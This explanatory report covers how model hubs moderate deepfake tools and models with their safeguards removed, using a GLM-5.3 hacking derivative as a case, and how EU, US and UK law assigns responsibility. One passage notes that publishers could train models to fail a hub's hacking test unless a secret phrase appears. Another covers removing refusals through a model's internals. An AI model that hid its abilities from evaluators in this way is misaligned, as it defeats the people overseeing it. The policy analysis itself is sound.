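Hugging Face's policy combines several of these tests. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, it bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems and, separately, content that attempts to generate malicious code. It also bans sexual content created without explicit consent. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, staff can act on content outside the listed categories when advances in machine learning create new problems. This discretion helps with abuses that nobody predicted, but uploaders can't rely on the list to work out what is allowed. The policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas had recorded no change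 to it by October 2026.

Civitai adopted a simpler rule, announcing in its *Policy Update* (2025) that it was removing every model and image of a real person, including harmless ones. Moderators no longer have to judge whether a picture is suggestive or whether its subject consented, but the site loses fan art and satire along with the abuse.

#### Attack code on GitHub, npm and PyPI

Security researchers publish code that exploits known flaws so that others can test their systems. In 2021 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed an example that exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server. Hackers were already exploiting those flaws widely. Many researchers objected, because it is normal in their field to publish such code once a fix is available.

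GitHub then consulted the public for a month and narrowed its draft rule. The final version explicitly permits research into malware and exploits, and gives users a right of appeal, according to GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021). Under GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* policy, staff restrict such code only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. They usually require a login, and remove the code only as a last resort.

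npm, which GitHub owns, is stricter because programs install its packages automatically, often without the developer having chosen them. npm's *Dual-Use Content Policy* (2026) permits security tools if the maintainer declares them in the package's settings and includes a file that explains their legitimate use. The maintainer must confirm each release with a second login factor, and can't drop the declaration later without a review. Since July 2026, npm has also scanned new packages before release, and can publish, hold or block them. A publisher whose package npm blocks may receive a notice and a chance to appeal, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026).

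PyPI's *Acceptable Use Policy* borrows GitHub's text but reverses its meaning by extending the malware ban to code for security research. The policy's stated reason is that people use PyPI to install software, not to study it. It still includes GitHub's exception for dual-use code, so the rule partly contradicts itself.

A model hub resembles both GitHub and npm, since researchers study the models and programs also download them automatically. npm's declaration would work well on a hub, which could require anyone who publishes a model with its safeguards removed to say so and explain what they changed and why. Dishonest uploaders would omit the declaration, but the hub could then remove their models for that reason alone, without proving the uploader's intent. As evidence, it could compare the model's refusals with those of its parent.

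The npm declaration only has to carry over to later versions of the same package. On a model hub, someone could drop such a declaration by uploading a quantized copy under a new name, so the requirement would have to extend to derivatives.

Package registries' rules on names carry over less easily to model hubs. PyPI bans deceptively similar project names, although it considers the context. npm lets people request a name that could be confused with their company's, but its *Dispute Resolution* page doesn't guarantee a transfer. But an honestly labeled derivative often needs its parent model's name in the title. A hub should therefore act when the account or model card falsely implies that the original developer published the model.

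### The early cases

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open language model on over 130 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for far-right hate. He used the model, GPT-4chan, to post on the board more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added more warnings and turned off the browser demo and one-click deployment. Staff eventually blocked it completely, explaining that they could not find a licence or gate that would restrict it to research.

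The company discussed the decision on the model's public page, where Kilcher could reply. One user objected that "a model is a tool", and GPT-4chan could have helped researchers build hate speech detectors.

Hugging Face gave a less complete explanation in 2023, when it removed two models that could make Xi Jinping, China's president, appear to sing. Staff cited a ban on political activities in the licence of the voice software behind one of them. A co-founder also cited Hugging Face's own ban on impersonation without consent. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reported that the hub still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with Joe Biden, then the US president.

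The consent rule should have applied equally to models of Biden. Political pressure is a plausible explanation for the different treatment, because China had recently blocked Hugging Face. Hugging Face may also have received complaints only about the models of Xi. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because Hugging Face published a request for only one of the two removals, and that request was partly redacted. GitHub had received a similar request in 2021 that cited Chinese law. It published the letter and apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide.

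#### What has changed since

Hugging Face's rules have become clearer. Its 2023 policy banned anything that violated "an applicable License", so any odd condition in a component's licence could become a rule for the whole hub. The current clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*, refers to third parties' intellectual property rights and doesn't mention licences. A licence breach could still break the rules, but the rights holder would have a clearer role.

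GitHub has also filled a gap in its rules. In 2019 it removed copies of DeepNude, a program that undressed women in photographs, under a rule about obscene content. That rule was a poor fit for a tool, and Gorwa and Veale found several copies still online in 2023. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) proposed a rule about the tools themselves, modelled on its malware rule. GitHub's *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy now bans projects that promote making non-consensual sexual images, child abuse material or terrorist propaganda. Staff consider a project's configuration, marketing, documentation and links to other sites.

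Civitai changed its policy the most. In 2023 it allowed models of real people as long as the images were not suggestive, and relied largely on uploaders to label them. It later stopped people earning money from such content and made it harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. In May 2025 it banned the content entirely, after two years of criticism and a few weeks of pressure from payment companies. Civitai said it had to make the change that week to continue talks with those companies, and it also cited new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

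Enforcement has improved less than the rules. In July 2025 journalists sent Hugging Face links to models for making sexual images of celebrities. Many of the models were re-uploads from Civitai. The company removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. It did not ban the most prolific uploaders, whose accounts still held many similar models. When asked, it would not say whether it searched for such models itself or waited for reports.

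### Why one GLM-5.3 derivative came down

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. The derivative's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found similar models still online in November. One was another GLM-5.3 derivative without safeguards from the same publisher, who uses the name Audnai. It had a plainer name and an access gate. A second publisher described its own derivative as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that the model had written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not respond when asked why it had removed only one of the models.

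Its policy doesn't settle the question. Offensive security is a legitimate profession in which companies pay people to break into their systems. A model for this work is designed to gain access with permission, so it may not break the rule about unauthorized access. The rule about malicious code makes no exception for permission, and it closely fits the model that reportedly wrote ransomware. But read literally, the rule might also cover any good coding model.

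Two clearer rules would give different results. Under a purpose rule, the hub would remove any model whose name, description or linked pages promote it for cyberattacks. Under a capability rule, it would restrict any model that scores above a set threshold on a hacking test. The table assumes that the threshold is 10% on the browser test in which the original GLM-5.3 scored 12%, and that the model's derivatives kept its hacking ability.

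| Model | Purpose rule | Capability rule |
|---|---|---|
| Audnai's derivative "for offensive cyber" | Caught | Caught |
| Audnai's derivative with a plainer name | Missed | Caught |
| The other publisher's derivative "built for offensive cybersecurity" | Caught | Caught |
| The original GLM-5.3 | Missed | Caught |
| A weak model advertised as a hacking tool | Caught | Missed |

Neither rule matches what Hugging Face did. A rule based on purpose would explain why Audnai's plainer model stayed up, but not why the other publisher's model did. Perhaps someone complained about only one model.

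#### What the purpose rule would encourage

A purpose rule is quick to apply, because staff can read a model card in a minute, but it is also easy to evade. Audnai could have deleted four words from the name and uploaded the same weights again. If other publishers learned to do this, the hub would host the same models with less informative descriptions, and keyword searches would find fewer of them.

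The rule also puts honest publishers at a disadvantage, because a security company that clearly describes its testing model could have it removed, while a criminal could keep a similar model online by calling it "assistant-v2". A hub could reduce this problem by accepting a declared, authorised use, as npm does, and removing only models promoted for attacking other people. The narrower rule would still cover the ransomware advertisement unless the publisher could give a convincing defensive reason for it.

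#### What the capability rule would encourage

Renaming a model doesn't change its score, so a capability rule is harder to evade. But publishers could train a model to fail the hub's test unless the prompt contains a secret phrase. They could also upload an adapter by itself, which has no hacking ability until someone loads it with the base model, so the hub would have to test the two together.

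The larger problem is that the rule also restricts the original model. Fasano and colleagues believe that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly help malicious users, but that its abilities can also help people defend their systems. A capability score doesn't measure whether a model has safeguards, so the rule would give developers no reason to add them. A fixed threshold would also cover more models every year as ordinary coding models improve.

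#### A rule that uses both parent and derivative

A hub could avoid many of these problems by testing each base model's capability once and testing how often each derivative refuses harmful requests. If the base model is highly capable and a derivative answers harmful requests far more often than its parent, the hub would gate or disable the derivative, whatever its name.

This would catch all three GLM-5.3 derivatives and leave up storytelling models with their safeguards removed if their parent models can't hack anything. It would also be much cheaper than running a full hacking test on every upload. The hub might not need to test the base model itself, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to Fasano and colleagues. That was about two weeks before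 Hugging Face removed Audnai's model.

The rule depends on knowing the parent, so the hub would have to compare weights when an uploader doesn't name it. The rule would also miss a fine-tune that adds hacking skills to a weak base model. It would leave the original GLM-5.3 online, even though simple tricks often get past its safeguards. A hub that considers this unacceptable needs a separate rule for base models, and should apply it openly to the developer instead of removing only the derivatives.

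### Should hubs host safeguard-removed models?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Weidmann considers the safeguards a form of censorship. People who make such tools also point out that most questions a model refuses can have an innocent purpose, and that removing its refusals doesn't show what anyone will do with the model.

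The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face strengthens the argument for open models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Boudier (2026) explains in *Be Ready Before the Attack* that staff first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Such analysis involves submitting large amounts of real attack material, which a model with strict safeguards may refuse to process. Boudier therefore urges companies to have an open model running on their own machines before an attack happens.

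This is a good reason to keep capable open models available, but a weaker one for offering versions without safeguards to everyone. A security team that can run a large model can usually remove the safeguards itself, or identify itself to get access to a gated version. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in people hosting open models.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves. But he objects to distributing the modified models to anyone who wants them, which he says makes the hub "a natural magnet for the bad guys". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, called these models "certainly problematic".

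The disagreement is largely about how many extra people a ready-made download helps. In the tests of GLM-5.3, removing the safeguards made much less difference to an attacker who already knew a simple trick for getting past them. Woodward's argument is therefore strongest for people with little skill, and Weidmann's for experts, who could get most of the same help from the original model.

Andrew Arditi feels "a bit torn" about the question. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small part of a model's internals controls whether it refuses a request. The finding helped researchers understand how safeguards work, and it also showed everyone else how to remove them.

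For highly capable models, gated access with real identity checks seems better than either removal or open access. The checks would delay a security team by a day and deter many casual attackers. Restricted models can still be useful. Approved defenders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a limited group, to find over 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But Anthropic kept the weights, whereas anyone who passed a hub's checks could download a model's weights and republish them. Identity checks would also exclude researchers who need to stay anonymous, so hubs should require them only for models whose abilities justify excluding those researchers.

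### What a decision record should contain

Hugging Face has said nothing about GLM-5.3, so uploaders have to guess which part of Audnai's model broke the rules. With a short written record, uploaders would know, and staff would be more likely to notice if they treated similar models differently.

The record should start with the exact version of the model, a saved copy of its card, and any test results beside its parent's results on the same test. It should also list the most similar models on the hub and explain any difference in treatment. In the Xi case, that would have meant recording why the Biden models could stay.

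The record should then quote the clause that the model broke and explain why a milder action would not have been enough. For Audnai's model, staff would have had to decide whether the problem was the advertisement, which the publisher could edit, or the lack of safeguards, which the plainer version shared.

The owner should receive this explanation, along with any changes that would allow the model to return. Sometimes the hub should act before notifying the owner, because a malware author could use an early warning to move the files elsewhere. The person who reported the model also needs an answer, and sometimes privacy. Reporting a repository on Hugging Face opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. If someone reports a model that makes nude images of them, the discussion could attract more users to it. Hugging Face also accepts reports by e-mail, which is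 safer, but the report button should offer a private option too.

Appeals should go to someone who did not make the original decision. PyPI treats every moderation action as permanent, which is hard to defend given how often malware scanners are wrong. Hugging Face accepts complaints by e-mail, but its policy sets no deadline for a reply. Users can also go to a certified outside body. Interest in a new model fades within weeks, so a slow reply is of little use to the publisher even if the appeal succeeds.

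The hub should publish totals for each rule: how many reports it received, what action it took, how long that took and how many appeals succeeded. Hugging Face has a public collection of takedown requests from governments and companies, which held ten requests in November 2023, but hubs should also count decisions that begin with an ordinary user's report. If a hub acted on 90% of complaints about political satire and 10% of complaints about sexual deepfakes, readers could see that from the totals without learning who the victims were.

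## Who is legally responsible

A hub can set stricter rules than the law requires, but the law determines what it has to remove and whom a regulator can fine. In 2024 Gorwa and Veale wrote that hubs operated in "a sort of regulatory vacuum", between laws on platforms and laws on AI. Legislators had written the platform laws for posts and videos, and the AI laws for companies that develop or use AI. Newer laws fill part of the gap, mainly for tools that make sexual images.

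### The EU's rules for hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act covers companies that store what their users upload. Under Article 6, a host isn't liable for an illegal file if it doesn't know about the file, or if it quickly removes or blocks the file once it does. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor uploads, but Article 7 lets a host look for illegal models voluntarily without losing its protection from liability.

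Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to let people report illegal content electronically. The host legally counts as knowing about the content if a careful reader of the report could see that it is illegal without a detailed legal examination. Someone who writes only that a model is dangerous has probably not met this standard, while a woman who gives the exact address of an adapter and shows that it makes nude images of her is much more likely to meet it.

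In a 2021 case about YouTube and the file host Uploaded, the EU's Court of Justice held that an operator must know about specific illegal content, and that general awareness of a problem isn't enough. A report that Hugging Face "has a deepfake problem" would therefore not make it liable for every deepfake model it stores.

The DSA also sets no fixed deadline for removal. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with new American and British rules that require platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours.

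#### Whether weights can be illegal content

Article 3 of the DSA defines illegal content as information that breaks EU or national law, either in itself or in relation to an activity. Weights are information, so the definition can include them, but someone still has to identify the law that a particular file breaks.

Gorwa and Veale point out that a model can both contain content and work as a tool. Courts have disagreed about when weights contain content. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image model, were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's photographs. A week later a Munich court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could reproduce.

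Both were first-instance copyright rulings, and the evidence of copying differed between them. But the Munich ruling gives people in the EU an argument that some weights are illegal because of what they contain. The tool argument matters more for most harmful derivatives, because a model that digitally undresses people may not have memorised any illegal pictures.

Data protection law could also expose a hub to liability. In December 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia* that an online marketplace was responsible for the personal data in an anonymous advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court did not let the marketplace use the hosting rules to escape that responsibility. A person whose face an adapter reproduces might try the same argument against a hub, although it is unclear how far the ruling extends beyond marketplaces.

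#### Extra duties for very large platforms

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) shows how a company can avoid this duty. The social network X published three annual risk reports without assessing its built-in chatbot, Grok. Users then used Grok to generate at least 23,000 sexual images of children, which spread on X.

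A hub that reached the threshold could similarly assess its model files but leave out its Spaces. The Commission's investigation of X may establish which connected services a platform must include.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act gives most duties to "providers", the people or companies that develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name. The only models it regulates directly are general-purpose ones, according to Hugging Face's *Open Source Developers Guide to the EU AI Act*. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold for general-purpose models at 10²³ training operations for those that can generate language, or images or video from text, according to EU Reporter.

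A developer can place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market by uploading it to a public hub for the first time. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) lists this among several routes. The AI Act's rules for these models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties, such as documenting the added training data, cover only the modification.

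#### An example

Suppose Northwind trained its 8-billion-parameter chat model on 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments). A common estimate of the training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Who | What they do | Operations | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northwind | Trains the model on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100% |
| Ana | Fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0007% |
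| A large company | Continues the training with 6 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% |
| quantbox | Quantizes Ana's version | Almost none | Almost 0% |

Northwind's model took 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, which is above 10²³, so it counts as general-purpose. Anyone who modifies it becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that computation, or 2.4 × 10²³ operations. The large company exceeds this threshold and becomes a provider, while Ana would have to use 50,000 times as much computation as she did to become one.

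If Northwind kept its training figures secret, Ana could use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²³ operations. Her fine-tune would still be about 7,000 times too small to reach it. The fallback is much higher for the most powerful models. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose a "systemic risk", and it gives their providers extra duties.

#### What the threshold misses

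Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, so someone who published GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed would not become a provider under this test. The test also applies to each modification separately. If three people modified a model in turn, each using 30% of the original computation, none of them would cross the threshold, even though together they would have used 90%.

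A much lower threshold would require hundreds of thousands of hobbyists to write documentation, but would do little to stop a person who removes safeguards on purpose. The one-third rule is reasonable for deciding who should keep technical records, but governments need a different rule for deciding who is responsible for harmful changes.

#### What open-source developers still have to do

Developers who release a general-purpose model under an open licence, and publish its weights and architecture, don't have to prepare the full technical documentation. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk or to models whose licence forbids commercial use.

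The Act treats AI systems differently. An open-source system is mostly exempt unless it is high-risk, must meet transparency rules or is banned. High-risk systems are used in sensitive areas, such as screening job applicants. Anyone who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider, however little computation the change takes.

The original provider then has to share documentation and known failures, and give access for testing. It can avoid this by clearly stating in advance that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. But the high-risk rules are not yet in full effect because the EU postponed them in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

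### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on nudification tools to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Nobody may place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

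The ban applies to suppliers in two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make this material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, a user can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

Most of the image editors that failed the AI Forensics test would probably meet the second description, because a plain six-word request was enough to make them fail. The regulation suggests safeguards such as filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and checking prompts and outputs. These safeguards have to match current good practice and visibly reduce the risk, including from people who try to get around them, but they don't have to be perfect.

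#### Weights, adapters and Spaces

The ban covers AI systems, which the AI Act names separately from general-purpose models, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds components such as a user interface, a distinction that *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* takes from the Act's Recital 97. A Space has an interface, unlike a file of weights.

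Alexandersson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on the blog of a Swedish internet-rights group. The ban can cover someone who modifies a model and offers a finished undressing application, but it is less clear that it covers someone who only shares the weights. The table shows the most likely position of each person or company.

| Who | Does the ban apply? | Why |
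|---|---|---|
| Owner of a Space that undresses people | Yes, if that is its purpose or it lacks adequate safeguards | A Space combines a model with an interface |
| Uploader of weights or an adapter | Unclear | The file may be only a component of a system |
| Hub that stores the file | Probably not | The uploader supplied it first, and it may not be a system |
| Hub that runs another person's Space | Unclear | The owner offers the Space, but the hub's computers make the images |
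| Hub with its own image editor | Yes, on the same conditions as a Space's owner | The hub is the provider |
| Person who undresses someone in a photo at work | Yes | The ban covers deliberate use |
| Person who does this privately | Probably not | The Act's definition of a user excludes personal, non-professional activity |

The hub's legal position depends partly on the phrase "placing on the market", which in the AI Act means supplying something for the first time. A company that passes on another provider's system is a distributor. The Act gives distributors some duties for high-risk systems, but the nudification ban doesn't mention distribution.

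There is a good argument that the ban covers some weights. Legislators mentioned "open-source releases" when explaining in the regulation how a provider should correct misuse, so they expected the ban to reach at least some of them. An undressing adapter that works as soon as someone opens it in a common image program is also very close to a finished tool. But if courts treated the adapter as a system, an uploader's liability could depend on what other people's software does with the file.

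The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. The final version could settle how regulators treat adapters, although only the courts can give a binding interpretation.

Stan describes the argument that a ban on apps targets the wrong thing because the tools are on Hugging Face. The criticism is fair for model weights, but a Hugging Face Space can be an illegal system even if nobody calls it an app.

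The ban also makes the DSA more useful to victims. Someone can now report an undressing Space as an illegal product without first finding an illegal image it made. If the report is clear enough, the hub has to act quickly or risk losing its protection from liability as a host. For hubs, this indirect effect may matter more than the ban itself.

Alexandersson writes that the ban also applies to private individuals. This seems too broad, because the 2026 regulation left the Act's exception for personal, non-professional use unchanged. A person who makes such images privately could still face prosecution under national criminal law.

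#### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to small and medium-sized ones. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face at most €140,000. If Hugging Face became part of Nvidia and broke the ban, regulators would presumably base the 7% on the whole group's turnover.

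Jarovsky also describes a labelling rule that took full effect on the same day. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read. Many owners of Spaces may not realise that the rule could apply to them.

National authorities enforce the ban against most systems. The Commission's AI Office is generally responsible when the same company, or companies in the same group, made both the general-purpose model and the system built on it. A national authority would therefore usually handle an amateur's Space that undresses people in photos. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

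On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudifiers, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they prevented the spread of these tools. It did not ask Hugging Face. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that nine of the biggest nudification sites were still online that day. One day is too short a time to judge the ban, but this suggests that few large operators had closed in advance.

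### Hosted models under American law

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most lawsuits that treat them as the publisher of another person's information. It doesn't block federal criminal charges or intellectual property claims. A website loses the protection for information it helped create or develop.

A hub has a strong argument that Section 230 covers the weights it stores, because another person made and uploaded the file. A plaintiff could reply that the claim concerns a defective product, not published information. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted a similar distinction in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), which concerned the design of Snapchat's speed filter. But Snap designed that filter itself, whereas a hub usually has no part in designing its users' models.

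The argument is weaker for Spaces. When a user submits a photograph, a computer that the hub operates produces an image that nobody uploaded. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the same court denied protection to a website that required its users to answer discriminatory questions. The court asked whether the site had materially contributed to what made the content illegal. A hub could answer that it supplies the same neutral computing power to every Space, and that the owner's code and the user's prompt determine the image.

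During oral argument at the Supreme Court in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect text that an AI system generates. His comment has no legal force, and it concerned a company running its own AI, which is a simpler case than a hub running someone else's.

#### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

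This law covers images but not the models that make them. The Joint Economic Committee letter notes that people who upload image models to Hugging Face can display sample pictures on the model's page. Suppose someone publishes an adapter there that makes nude images of a particular teacher, with four samples on its page. The teacher can have the four pictures removed within two days, but the Act doesn't require Hugging Face to remove the adapter, which can make thousands more.

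#### Lawsuits and bills

Lawsuits over sexual AI images have mainly targeted companies that make or run the tools. Vergnolle cites a complaint accusing xAI, Grok's developer, of failing to install "industry-standard guardrails". That claim is easier to argue against a company that controls both the model and the service than against a hub that stores a model someone else uploaded. The company FriendliAI sued Hugging Face for patent infringement in 2023, but that suit concerned Hugging Face's own software for running models.

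Two bills from 2025 would address modified models or their hosts more directly. The NO FAKES Act, as introduced in April, would create liability for distributing a product or service designed mainly to imitate a specific person without permission. An adapter trained on one actor's face could fit that description. Hosts would be protected if they removed unauthorised material after a valid notice.

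The AI LEAD Act, introduced that September, would let people sue over defective AI systems. A company that deploys a system and substantially modifies it could be liable as if it were the developer. Removing safeguards could well count as a substantial modification, even though it takes almost no computation. This test would be a better way to assign responsibility for harm than the EU's one-third rule, but courts would have to decide case by case what "substantial" means.

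Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will have to start again.

### Britain's offence for model files

The UK's crime and policing legislation, introduced in February 2025, includes an offence aimed at models that generate child sexual abuse images. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted for that purpose, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes "any information in electronic form", which is broad enough to cover model weights and adapters.

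Prosecutors have to show that someone made or adapted the model for this use, so an ordinary image model that a criminal could misuse falls outside the offence. They don't have to show that the file is a complete AI system, as they might under the EU's ban, or that the weights contain illegal pictures, which would be hard after the *Getty* ruling.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act applies to services with links to the UK where users can encounter what other users upload. It defines content to include "data of any description", so it can cover a model hub even if the hub hosts no pictures. Services must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce that risk, and remove illegal content once they know about it.

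Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies or internet providers to stop serving a site. Ofcom has less power over a harmful model that is legal to possess, because the duties on illegal content depend on an underlying offence.

Civitai blocked British users in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply with the Act. The block kept most of them from reaching any of its models, harmful or harmless. It did not affect users in other countries, and people in Britain could still look for copies on other hubs.

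### How officials reacted to the July audit

Two days after AI Forensics published its audit of Hugging Face, Senator Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, sent the company a list of questions. Hassan asked:

- what review a Space went through before it became public
- how many Spaces the company had identified as able to make non-consensual intimate images, and how many it had removed
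- whether it had tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, and what prevented it
- who was responsible for preventing misuse: the hub, the Space's operator, the model's developer or an outside service
- how a person could report a Space or model that someone had used to make intimate images of them

Hassan requested answers by 20 August 2026. Hugging Face does not appear to have published any, and the letter can't force it to reply. Hassan's question about responsibility is especially important because a court would also need to know which of these companies could have prevented the harm. A count of the Spaces that Hugging Face had already identified would help establish what it knew.

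In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Pharos is the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content, so it could look for crimes by particular users. Arcom, the media regulator, oversees the DSA in France and could examine how the hub handles reports. The Commission has its strongest DSA powers over very large platforms.

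A referral isn't a finding that Hugging Face broke the law. The nudification ban did not yet apply in July, so the authorities had to rely on other laws. The same Space could be a much clearer violation if someone reported it today.

### How the EU treats software repositories

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, is clearer than the AI Act about the legal position of hosts. According to Recital 20, hosting software on an open repository, including a package manager, does not by itself count as supplying a product. A repository counts as a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity.

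Hosting a package therefore doesn't make PyPI responsible for its security. Manufacturers that build commercial products from those packages have to check them and deal with vulnerabilities. The law also creates a category of "open-source software steward" for organisations that support particular projects over time. Stewards need a security policy and must cooperate with authorities, but they don't face fines. Some duties to report vulnerabilities and incidents began in September 2026, and most of the law will apply from December 2027.

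Legislators could use the same approach for weights. A hub that only stores a model would not be its supplier, while a company that sells a product built on the model would have to check it. This works less well when no such company is involved, because a person who downloads an undressing model for private use, for example, has no reason to make it safer.

The comparison to a package registry also fails for Spaces. PyPI delivers packages that users run elsewhere, but a hub can run a Space on its own machines and see how much people use it. Hugging Face also charges some owners for faster hardware. These activities are closer to those of a cloud company.

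### Should hubs be liable?

The case for making hubs liable rests on what they know, what they control and how they earn money. Hugging Face has received a detailed audit and a letter from a senator, so it can't reasonably claim to be surprised by the problem. It can switch off a Space within minutes, and it benefits from the traffic even when a particular model earns it nothing.

Victims may have nobody to pursue except the platform that hosts the model. An uploader can use a pseudonym and live in another country, and the base model's developer may have published a harmless model that a stranger later altered. An AI Forensics researcher told WIRED that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse Hugging Face from responsibility for the predictable results of the tools it hosts. The Senate letter cites Chau and He (2025), who argue that companies controlling AI infrastructure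 should take reasonable steps once they learn of harm.

The main argument against making hubs liable is that they would remove too many models. Suppose a hub earns €1 a year from an obscure model and would owe €100,000 if the model turned out to be illegal. If the hub cared only about money, it would delete the model whenever it thought the chance of illegality was above 1 in 100,000. Almost any model that draws human bodies could exceed that threshold, including one for medical students, and the hub would bear none of the students' loss if it deleted the model.

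A penalty that applies only when a hub ignores a valid report would reduce this problem. The hub could keep the medical model without risking a penalty until someone sent a valid report. But people can send false reports, and a hub that fears a penalty may act on all of them. The DSA partly guards against this by entitling uploaders to a reason for each removal and a way to appeal.

Another objection is that liability would favour large hubs. If testing image-editing Spaces required a team that cost €500,000 a year, Nvidia could easily pay for it, but a volunteer hub would have to close. Civitai's departure from the UK shows that even a well-known company can be forced out of a market. If one company ended up hosting nearly all open models, users would also have fewer alternatives when it made mistakes.

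Shultz and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the EU's strongest duties cover only the largest platforms while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They found 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it on such sites. They want the nudification ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models, and they want hosts, payment companies and app stores to be required to check whom they serve. Exempting every small hub would exclude some of the worst ones.

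Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more provisions when it has not yet enforced the ones it has. This is persuasive for Spaces, because the nudification ban and the DSA already give regulators enough to test a case against the owner of an undressing Space, and against a hub that ignores a clear report about one. But better enforcement can't settle whether the ban applies to a weights file that has no interface.

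The case for additional liability is strongest for Spaces that a hub runs on its own machines. AI Forensics' prototype showed that most of them can be tested automatically. Testing them would also cover far fewer items than testing the whole collection of models. It would be reasonable to require hubs to test image editors before promoting them in search or rankings. Small hubs could share a testing service so that the cost would not force them to close.

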